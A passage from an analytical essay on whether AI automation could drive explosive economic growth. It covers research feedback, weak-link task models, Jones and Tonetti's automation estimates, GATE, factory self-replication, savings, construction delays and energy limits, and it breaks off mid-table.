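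He concludes that machine research doesn't necessarily cause explosive growth, because that would take an explosion in computing. This is correct as long as computing capacity grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the economy. But if output pays for computers, better technology produces more output from the same computers, and so more money for new ones. Capacity then grows faster and faster, even if computers never get cheaper.

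Adding Restrepo's research equation to the earlier formula for capacity shows how quickly growth accelerates. With a β of 3.1, each tenfold increase in capacity raises the growth rate by about 75%. An economy that starts at 35% growth reaches 69% after six years and 139% after another three. Output becomes infinite after about 12 years in these equations, which leave out whatever would stop growth before then.

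The feedback is even stronger if computers do research on chips. With a β of 0.2, research effort growing at *g* would make chips improve at five times *g*. But if spending on chips doesn't fall, computing capacity grows at least as fast as its price drops, and research effort grows with it. No constant growth rate satisfies both conditions, so progress would keep speeding up. Steady progress requires a β above 1. The data behind the 0.2 estimate end in 2014, and manufacturers have since come much closer to the physical limits on shrinking transistors, so β is probably higher now, but whether it exceeds 1 is unknown.

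Growth is very different while research still needs people. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied 151 computer-vision models to measure how much AI research relies on computing. They estimate that a firm doing this kind of research would use about five times as much capital, relative to labour, as US science and engineering does now. If all US research became like that, productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years.

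In the paper's model, economic growth remains proportional to population growth because computers make scientists more productive without replacing them. But the ratio of economic growth to population growth rises with the importance of computing, and it has no upper limit. With the paper's example values, the model no longer has a steady growth rate once capital accounts for 56% of research costs. Capital's share in US science and engineering today is between 3% and 20%, depending on the field.

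### The case for explosive growth

These feedbacks are examples of increasing returns. If an economy doubled its machines and machine workers, it could double its output with the technology it already had. The extra machines would also produce new ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output would eventually more than double.

Davidson argues that something similar has already happened. For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. By his figures, world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from there to 3%. Then, from about 1880, people began to have fewer children as they got richer. More output no longer meant more researchers, and growth stopped accelerating. AI could restart the process because an economy can use extra output to make more AI workers, as it once used extra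 food to support more people.

A curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson doesn't take this literally, but he calls growth of over 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth accelerates if the share of income earned by inputs the economy can make, plus 1/β, is more than 1, where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β puts 1/β at 0.32, so the inputs the economy can't make must earn less than 32% of income. Natural resources now earn less than 5%, according to the estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite. If they kept that share and were the only such input left after full automation, ideas would have to get harder to find more than six times as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate to prevent acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread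 automation followed by growth of 30% or more this century.

The historical part of the argument is weaker than the mathematics. In his review of Davidson's report, *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones points out that growth may have stayed near zero for most of history and then jumped once, in the nineteenth century. The tenfold increases also depend on guesses about ancient growth rates, and if growth was once exactly zero, it has already risen by an infinite factor. Jones thinks the solid fact is a rise of about three percentage points, which is no precedent for a rise of 30.

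Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive, but replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth as absurd, but it gives no reason to expect growth that fast.

Jones's more serious objection is that more machines often don't produce more of what people want. If AI drove all the cars, doubling the number of cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might cause more traffic jams. A large improvement would take a new kind of vehicle, so the limit is invention. Invention needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments take time. An AI with a brilliant theory of physics might have to wait years for a particle collider big enough to test it.

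Davidson answers that the economy could grow a great deal before it met such limits. AI could give everyone expert advice in medicine, law or engineering, and guide workers or robots through practical jobs. World income would rise a hundredfold if everyone could consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. Jones considers this a different argument, about poor countries catching up, and says AI would also have to solve their problems with corruption and conflict. But he finds a decade of 30% growth more plausible than 30% growth that continues indefinitely.

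FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that such models are highly sensitive to the returns they assume. In the simplest one, growth fades away if returns are slightly below constant, and output goes to infinity if they are slightly above. Steady growth in that model requires exactly constant returns, so the objection is a serious problem for steady growth. It is less of a problem for explosive growth, because Erdil and Besiroglu get acceleration over a wide range of values.

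FAI also doubts that the return to research would stay at 0.32 as AI researchers multiplied, and expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. This objection is harder to answer, because the estimate comes from decades in which US research effort grew by only about 4% a year, and no data exist for growth ten times as fast.

### Evidence from AI research

AI companies already use AI for much of their own research, so the feedback should appear there first. The most detailed outside study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks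 about twice as fast as before. More computing for training didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of it to help from AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months before, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

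The size of the speed-up is still uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

A single speed-up doesn't show that the process will feed on itself either. For that, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of the next one. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that the speed-up from AI was only 1.2 times in May. If it really rose to 1.7 times by November, the gains in research speed more than offset the added difficulty over those six months.

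AI research may also be unusually easy to accelerate. Researchers can test most ideas by running a program, so testing speeds up as computing gets more plentiful. In other fields, researchers have to grow cells or build prototypes, so Benjamin Jones's objection that experiments take time applies more strongly. If untested ideas pile up across science, technology across the economy will improve more slowly than AI does.

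### When growth would match the pace of computing

A single formula can cover most of these cases. Suppose computers get cheaper at a rate *p*, and the economy spends a constant share of output on them. Let *f* be the share of income that goes to inputs whose quantity is fixed, including people wherever machines can't replace them. Capacity grows at *g* + *p*, where *g* is now the growth of output. Output gains 1 − *f* times that rate from having more computers, and 1/β times that rate from machine research. Solving for *g* gives

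*g* = *p*(1 − *m*)/*m*, where *m* = *f* − 1/β.

Without machine research, *m* equals *f*. The table assumes that the price of computing halves every two years and that 1/β is 0.32. It leaves out ordinary capital; including it would make growth faster.

| Fixed inputs' share of income | Doubling time without machine research | Doubling time with machine research |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 9 years | 2 years |
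| 50% | 2 years | 5 months |
| 32% | 11 months | No steady rate; growth accelerates |
| 5% | 5 or 6 weeks | No steady rate; growth accelerates |

Output grows exactly as fast as computers get cheaper when the fixed share is 50% without machine research, or 82% with it. Growth is slower than that if the fixed share is higher, and faster if it is lower. Machine research makes growth accelerate if the fixed share is below 32%.

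If an economy automated its work gradually, its growth could therefore match the fall in computing prices for a time and then overtake it. Growth would be slower than that while people still earned most of the income, and would speed up as machines took over more of the work. If chips stopped getting cheaper before the fixed share dropped below 32%, growth from computing would fade instead, because every steady rate in the table is proportional to *p*.

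The table also assumes that people's share of income falls as machines take over their work. If the remaining human tasks are essential and hard to replace, people's share could rise instead, and growth could stay well below the pace of computing even if most work were automated.

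## Tasks that lag behind: the case for slow acceleration

Automating most of an economy's work doesn't necessarily make the economy grow quickly. If output needs every task, the tasks that machines can't do become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, and they limit total output. Jones's 2026 essay focuses on these weak links. Someone with a desktop computer can use 100 million times as many transistors as people could in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

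The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 cold weather stiffened one of its rubber seals, called an O-ring, and the seal's failure destroyed the whole shuttle. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of economic development after the O-ring. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares the economy to a car. Some of the car's parts could probably withstand 300 miles an hour, but its top speed depends on the parts that can't.

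Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harm. Growth speeds up only after machines take over the great majority of the links, while someone using AI to attack the financial system has to break only one link.

### The gain from making some tasks free

Sort the economy's tasks into two groups, which produce amounts *X* and *Z*. Total output is

*Y* = (*aX*^(−*k*) + *bZ*^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*), with *k* = (1 − σ)/σ

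where *a* and *b* set the importance of each group and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, *k* is positive, so *X*^(−*k*) shrinks as *X* grows. Suppose machines make *X* infinitely plentiful. Its term disappears, and output is *b*^(−1/*k*) times *Z*. That is a finite amount, and only more *Z* can raise it.

To put a number on the gain, let *s* be the share of income that the first group earned beforehand. The second group earned the rest, and with competitive markets that share equals its part of the sum:

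1 − *s* = *bZ*^(−*k*) / *Y*^(−*k*).

Raising both sides to the power −1/*k* shows that output grows by the factor

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − *s*), which programmers know as Amdahl's law. If a program spends 90% of its time on work that a faster chip can do instantly, it finishes in a tenth of the time, and no chip can speed it up further.

| Share of income earned by the tasks that become free | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.5 | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.2 |
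|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.005 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 |

Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.5% richer at 0.2. The elasticity matters far more for tasks that earn 90% of income, where the gain would be tenfold at 0.5 and 78% at 0.2. Spread over 20 years, the tenfold gain would add 11.5 percentage points to annual growth, and the 78% gain would add less than three.

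According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. This matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2.

These are small gains for infinite productivity, partly because the formula holds the amount of other work fixed. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. Suppose that cognitive workers earn a third of national income, other workers a third and capital a third, and that σ is 0.3. Under the formula, output rises by 19%. If all the cognitive workers moved and were as good at the other jobs as the people already there, other human work would double and output would rise by 48%.

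In the 90% case, moving all the freed people and machines to the remaining tenth of tasks would multiply output by another factor of ten. The total gain would be 100-fold at σ = 0.5 and 18-fold at σ = 0.2. Real workers couldn't all retrain that well, so the actual gain would fall between these figures and those from the static formula, which is best read as giving the gain before anyone changes jobs.

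### How much past growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti, another Stanford economist, looked for weak links in US economic growth since 1950. They used official productivity accounts for the whole private business sector from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture from 1950 to 2021. They also studied four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers, motor vehicles, retail, and publishing, which includes software.

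In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the person barely does. Total factor productivity then follows

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

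Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and anything that helps people and machines equally. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do.

Separating the two requires knowing how many tasks machines took over each year, which official statistics don't record. Jones and Tonetti estimated this using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres or managing the factory. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade, and the economists averaged the results.

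By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

As machines take over tasks, people crowd into the remaining ones, which raises output per worker by the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, the value the two economists prefer, that comes to 2.4% a year. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year, so crowding accounts for all of the growth and leaves a baseline of −0.1%. Yet total factor productivity grew 1.2% a year. Since capital earned 35% of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every sector, and 9.5 in the computer industry.

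All these leads are minimums, and they depend on the assumption that newly automated tasks had used at least as much labour as the average task people still did. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

They also ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken on a new task. The output of the same third of tasks would have kept getting cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The share of growth lost would have been 28% in agriculture and, in the industries studied from 1987, between 20% (computers) and 57% (motor vehicles).

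A real freeze could have slowed growth even more, because inventors would have had less reason to improve machines that nobody could put to new uses. Either way, the result supports the main point about weak links. Better computers doing the same jobs eventually add very little, and growth has depended on finding new jobs for them.

The weakest part of the evidence is the ChatGPT measurement. If the true automation rate were half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it would be negative. The March 2026 version of the paper gives no margins of error for these estimates, though the economists plan to produce them by repeating the exercise many times. The fixed list of tasks also leaves out work that didn't exist in 1950, such as repairing computers. The economists treat this as a new way of doing an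 old task, which may make the economy look more automated than it is.

The elasticity they use is a safer assumption. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks (σ) should be lower, because those estimates also include the effect of firms handing whole tasks to machines. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation would still have removed at least 57% of productivity growth.

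### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run their model forwards. The economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines much more than people, so machines take over more tasks, in research as well as production. This raises output, which funds more research. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their own tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection.

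If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth would rise from 2% a year to about 2.5% in the second half of this century. Output would then double every 28 years instead of every 35.

The other simulation assumes that the whole economy uses machines like the computer industry's. Jones labels it "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026. Growth reaches 7.3% around 2030 and 13% around 2040, when output would double about every five years. In the March paper, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

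The figures have changed as the work has progressed. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the machines' lead at five points. The other February figures come from Jones's slides. Several charts show values without years, so the years in the table are approximate.

| | February 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
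| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 5 | at least 3 | not given |
| Growth around 2060 if past patterns continue | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income per person around 2060, compared with steady growth | 19% higher | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Growth around 2040 with Moore's law everywhere | not given | 9.6% | 13% |

The March paper's introduction puts 2.5% growth in 2075, but growth in its chart seems to reach that rate about 15 years earlier. The May slides give no date for infinite income, but growth is faster in them than in the March paper, so infinite income should come before 2060.

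The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, well above actual US growth since then, so its dates are too early even if its mechanism is right. But it is milder than its name suggests. Its machines improve by about 10% a year, doubling in productivity every seven years, whereas Moore's law means doubling every two. Total factor productivity in the computer industry grew 12.8% a year. The accounting assigns up to nine percentage points of that to baseline growth, such as better products, and the simulation leaves this part out.

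Growth in the very long run depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti try three possibilities: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve.

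In the in-between case growth heads for 19% a year, but that number means little. It comes from the formula

long-run growth of output per person = Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth, set at 1%, and Φ measures how strongly automation, ideas and output feed back on each other. The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95. A Φ of 0.90 would give growth of 9%, and at 1 or above there is no steady rate at all. For the computer-industry simulation Φ is about 2, so growth explodes, though weak links still delay the explosion by about 40 years.

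### How fast automation would have to go

The same model shows what it would take for output to grow as fast as computing. While labour's share of income is steady,

growth of output per person = people's own improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ).

If σ is 0.3, growth of 34.7% a year requires machines to take over 24% of the remaining human tasks each year, which halves the number of those tasks every three years. Halving them would take 41 years at the historical rate of automation and 16 or 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2% a year.

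The required automation rate is 27% a year if the elasticity σ is 0.2 and 17% if it is 0.5, and both are at least ten times the historical rate. So an economy held back severely by weak links could still grow as fast as computing power, but only if it automated those tasks far faster than any economy has so far.

### Does general-purpose AI break the trend?

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who went to one of Jones's talks, thinks automation is about to go that fast, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. A combine harvester can only harvest crops, but about a decade ago AI systems began to learn skills that carry over from one task to another. On this view, a century of automation by single-purpose machines is weak evidence about what comes next. The productivity data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show a change.

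The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is correct for long-run growth in Restrepo's theorem and in the full-automation case in Jones and Tonetti, where the elasticity drops out. But σ matters until the last essential human task is automated, and it would matter again if energy or materials became the weak link. Bayesian Investor accepts that energy would still limit growth.

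Both simulations use the same elasticity (σ), and the difference between growth of 2.6% and growth of 13% or more comes from how fast machines improve. This suggests that the post is wrong to attribute Jones's slow growth almost entirely to his low elasticity.

The disagreement is therefore about when tasks will be automated, especially physical ones. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, arguing that robots' software can now learn well enough, so the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

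Jones would point to self-driving cars. Driverless cars first finished a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, more than 20 years ago, yet people still do most of the world's driving. The example shows how long the last few per cent of a task can take. It is weaker evidence about AI that learns many tasks at once, because the early driverless cars could only drive.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises different objections, none of them about σ. His main one is that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task together, whereas in reality inventors would concentrate on the weak links, because improving those is the most profitable.

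This would speed things up, but firms have always had good reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects their efforts. Directed research helps to explain a departure from that rate only if AI makes it easier to direct research at those tasks.

Coey thinks it might, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change model parameters that come from decades of data. He would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas in the model, so that AI could improve itself faster than it improves anything else.

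Another suggestion is to add digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as a third input, one that the economy can build by investing. Machines in the model can already replace people completely in a task, so digital workers would change the results only if they could do more tasks or got cheaper faster than other machines. Their effect would again depend on the pace of automation.

Coey's last point is that the model assumes a person doing a human task gets no help from machines. Many people now work with AI, and if that makes them faster at the lagging tasks, the weak links become less severe even though nobody has automated them.

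### Why Epoch AI's model gives fast growth

Epoch AI's GATE model, which projects growth of 30% a year by 2035, also has weak links, since it too divides work into tasks that substitute poorly for each other. It differs mainly in what drives automation. In GATE, investment in chips and research increases effective computing, which is raw computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The effective computing used to train AI determines what fraction of tasks machines can do, and the rest runs AI workers on those tasks.

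GATE makes automation follow the growth of AI computing, which is far faster than anything in the historical record of tasks. It also has investment rise when machines become more valuable, within limits on how quickly it can expand, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's simulations the economy always puts 20% of output into new capital.

A calculation much cruder than GATE shows why partial automation can be enough for very fast growth. Suppose machines take over half of all human tasks and do them in unlimited amounts, and people move to the other half. Each remaining task then has twice as many workers. If no other input is scarce, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − σ)).

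| Time taken to automate half of human tasks | Average growth, σ = 0.5 | Average growth, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 28% a year | 17% a year |
| 41 years (the historical pace) | 3.4% a year | 2.1% a year |

The total gain is the same at either speed, but fast automation concentrates it in a few years, and growth falls back if automation then stops. Growth differs eightfold between the rows but less than twofold between the columns.

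GATE's results therefore depend mostly on how much effective computing it would take to automate each task, which nobody knows. But when computing grows very quickly, even a large underestimate would delay automation only briefly. If effective computing grew tenfold a year, for example, a requirement a thousand times higher would postpone full automation by three years. The delay would be much longer if growth in computing slowed, as it would if spending on chips stopped rising.

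Comparing the headline numbers also requires some care because the models cover different economies. GATE covers the world economy, while Jones and Tonetti's model covers only the United States. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies GATE's growth rates to US GDP alongside other forecasts, though GATE's rates are global.

Jones has also worked on a model that produces fast growth despite weak links. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, sets σ at 0.5 and varies how much work AI does by the start of 2030. The paper models AI's effect on cognitive work only, and it assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

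| Scenario | Share of today's human work done with AI, 2030 | GDP growth in the year to 2030 | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, machines take over about 9% of the remaining human work each year between mid-2026 and 2030, five times the historical rate. Growth of 15% also requires enough investment to make the capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI. If the economy couldn't build that much capital in time, growth would be slower.

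Faster research contributes very little in any of the scenarios, because Korinek and colleagues assume that new ideas don't speed up automation itself. They say they have probably understated this effect. Their extreme case is therefore not an upper limit, though it already requires AI to go from doing almost none of the economy's work to almost a third of it in three and a half years.

### What evidence would settle it

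The most direct evidence would be a better measure of automation, repeated every year. People still did about 19% of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list in 2023. That share would be 17% in 2030 at the historical rate, or 9% if automation sped up at the end of 2026 to the pace that matches computing. Even a rough measure should detect a difference that large, especially if human experts checked a sample of the tasks rather than leaving them all to ChatGPT.

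AI does too little work so far to show which side is right. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with tasks making up 14% of human work, and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. Their three scenarios start from this same point, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Both sides would therefore expect ordinary growth in 2026.

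Computing's share of income would be another clue. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, that share falls as machines get better at tasks they already do and rises as they are put to new ones. It has fallen since 2000, which suggests that computers were getting cheaper faster than they were being put to new tasks. A rise lasting several years would suggest that this had reversed. Income from AI systems already doing the work would be better evidence than spending on AI chips, part of which is investment in the hope of future work.

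The two forecasts differ most clearly on physical work. If robots can rewire an old building more cheaply than an electrician by the early 2030s, the historical trend will have been a poor guide. If AI does most office work by then but electricians are still scarce, growth should slow after the initial gains, as the weak-link models predict.

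## What else would have to double

An economy of machine workers would also need factories, raw materials and electricity, and somebody would have to pay for all of it before it produced anything. If output doubles every two years, these inputs have to double about as fast, unless people find ways to use less of them per unit of output. Some shortages would only delay growth until people built more capacity, but others would end it, and energy is the firmest of these limits on Earth.

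### How much people would have to save

The growth rate in Hanson's model doesn't depend on saving, but the model does imply how much the economy invests, which can be worked out starting from the interest rate. Assume that people discount the future by 5% a year and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The standard formula linking interest rates to growth then gives an interest rate of about 9% before the switch to machine workers and 50% after it, when the economy grows 45% a year.

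Half of all income goes to ordinary capital. If that capital has to earn 50% a year, the stock is worth one year's output, and expanding it by 45% takes 45% of output. Computers get 27% of income, but they have to earn about 85% a year because they also lose 35% of their value each year, so the stock of computers is worth 32% of a year's output. The number of computers grows 80% a year, which takes another 25% of output. Total investment is therefore about 70% of output, compared with 25% before the switch.

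Hanson ignores depreciation. If ordinary capital depreciated by 5% a year, the shares would be 34% before the switch and 71% after it, so depreciation matters much less in the fast economy than in the slow one.

If investment rose overnight from 25% of output to 70%, consumption would fall from 75% to 30%. At 45% growth, consumption would return to its old level in about two years. People might refuse to cut back that far. If they valued an extra dollar only a quarter as much once they were twice as rich, the interest rate would be 95% and investment would take 40% of output. Growth in Hanson's model would still be 45%, but the economy would have less capital at any given date.

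Hanson (1998) treats saving as a more serious obstacle in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* Capital grows at the rate of return multiplied by the share of returns that owners reinvest. By his estimates, that share rose from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and it would be 90% in his machine-labour economy (growth of 45% on a return of 50%). Once owners reinvest almost everything, saving more adds little, and growth can rise only if investments earn more.

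Fast growth requires a higher return on the worst project anyone still undertakes, so a new technology has to improve almost every kind of production. A few excellent investments aren't enough, because investors race to be first into them, starting earlier and earlier until the extra profit is gone. Hanson doubted that any single invention could improve production so broadly, because production also needs land, energy, specialists, court rulings and permits. He thought the combined effect of all new technology might bring fast growth around 2150. Machine labour seems most likely to bring it sooner, since nearly every project uses labour, although robots can't supply land or permits.

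FAI also describes the opposite problem, too little consumption. If owners spent their whole income on more capital, production would outrun demand, profits would collapse, and the economy would fill with unused capital, like China's empty cities. Hanson's model avoids this because consumption also grows 45% a year. But people would have to find something worth buying with twice as much money every 18 months, and as FAI points out, even a rich car collector has only 24 hours in a day. When one reader asked who would buy all the output, another replied that governments in an arms race could absorb almost any amount. Without a buyer like that, limited demand could end fast growth before physical limits do.

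### Factories that build factories

Hanson's economy can turn output into working capital instantly. Damon Binder, a researcher at the US grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) how fast real industry could copy itself if robots and AI did all the work.

The growth rate is easy to calculate for a single product. If $100 of machines makes $60 of new machines a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and the owners keep them all, the stock grows 60% a year. Real industries buy from one another, so Binder uses US government tables showing what each of 398 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He then finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest rate. In his calculation, robots costing $30,000 each replace physical workers, and data centres with a capital cost of about $3,300 per worker do the thinking.

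The economy Binder models doubles in 1.2 years if plants run at emergency hours, and in nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for construction delays, poorer ores and a costlier renewable grid. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes 2.2 years at emergency hours and 1.2 years with nonstop operation. The calculation assumes no new inventions and no fall in the price of computers. Ordinary industry could apparently grow at about the pace of Moore's law if it didn't need workers, although the two rates are unrelated.

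The calculation measures physical output rather than GDP, and the fastest-growing economy mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings, though it could still serve consumers. In a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the flow of goods to people. He also argues that a few jobs that only people can do would not slow growth much at first. If one task in 20 still required people, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling every two years, that would take almost nine years.

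Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to start growing at full speed. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* simulates the shift to a faster-growing mix, measuring the economy's size by energy production because that is the slowest essential industry to expand. If half of output is saved and new capital takes half a year to start working, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Machinery output doubles within months. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed this up, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

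These times assume a planner who knows the best path and follows it, but real investors would waste some of their money. The simulation also leaves out inventions, which would speed things up. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder assumes full automation at the outset.

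In the best objection from Binder's readers, one doubted that makers of advanced chips could double their output every year, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by building more at once. But he conceded that his tables might hide the problem. They include chips in a broader industry, and an average across that industry can't show a shortage of one machine that only one producer knows how to make.

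### How long building takes

Robot production gives some idea of the delays. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers of precision gears could support about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly took off at the end of 2027. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

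That is still far fewer than the world's three billion workers. A robot running around the clock works as many hours as about four people, so replacing all of them would take up to 750 million robots. If manufacturers started at 10 million a year and doubled output annually, they would need about six years to build that many.

A robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Advanced chip plants and large power stations often take three years or longer, and power projects may also have to wait for a grid connection.

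The effect of such delays on growth is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose industry could grow 80% a year if new capital worked immediately. With a delay of *T* years, the capital that starts work today is what a smaller economy paid for *T* years ago, so growth falls to the rate *g* that solves

*g* = 0.8 × e^(−*gT*).

| Delay between paying for capital and using it | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
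| 1 year | 17 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 4 years | 31 months |

Even with a four-year delay, the economy would double every two and a half years. A delay that long corresponds to a building time of about eight years, since builders spend the average dollar about halfway through a project. Slow construction can therefore keep the economy from growing faster than computing power, but growth would still be exponential.

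Production of single products has grown this fast in wartime. Denain and Rivière report that during the Second World War, US output grew 2.8-fold a year for fighter planes and 4.5-fold a year for tanks. Much of that growth came from converting car factories. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry even with unlimited government money. Doubling everything in an economy at once would be more like building the rubber industry, because there would be no factories outside that economy to convert.

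### The shortages of 2026

AI is already growing partly by taking inputs from other industries. In December 2026, Android Authority reported market researcher IDC's estimate that supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half of the available memory-chip capacity.

This kind of growth can't go on for long. If AI already has half of the memory, its share can double only once more, which would leave nothing for phones, cars or ordinary computers. After that, memory production would have to grow as fast as AI does, unless engineers found ways to do the same work with less memory. High prices should encourage manufacturers to build more plants, so the shortage delays growth but doesn't end it. Still, it shows that spending can rise much faster than the supply of an essential part.

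AI's demand for electricity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, and that the power used to train the leading models has doubled every year. In Binder's simulation, a fully automated economy takes about four years to double its energy supply the first time. If AI were a large customer, the power industry could not keep up with its current growth.

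AI chips still use a small share of the world's power. At the 12 kilowatts that Binder allows for a server with eight H100 chips, the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that sellers had shipped by the end of 2025 would draw 30 gigawatts. The world uses close to 20,000 gigawatts. The present trouble with power is therefore the difficulty of getting generators and grid connections to the right place quickly enough, and it is little guide to how much energy the world could eventually produce.

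### Energy and heat

If power use grew from 20 terawatts at the pace of Moore's law, it would pass several physical limits within a few decades. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times what people use. Power use would reach that level after twelve and a half doublings, or 25 years.

| World power use, terawatts | What happens at that level | Years away if power use doubles every two years |
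|---|---|---|
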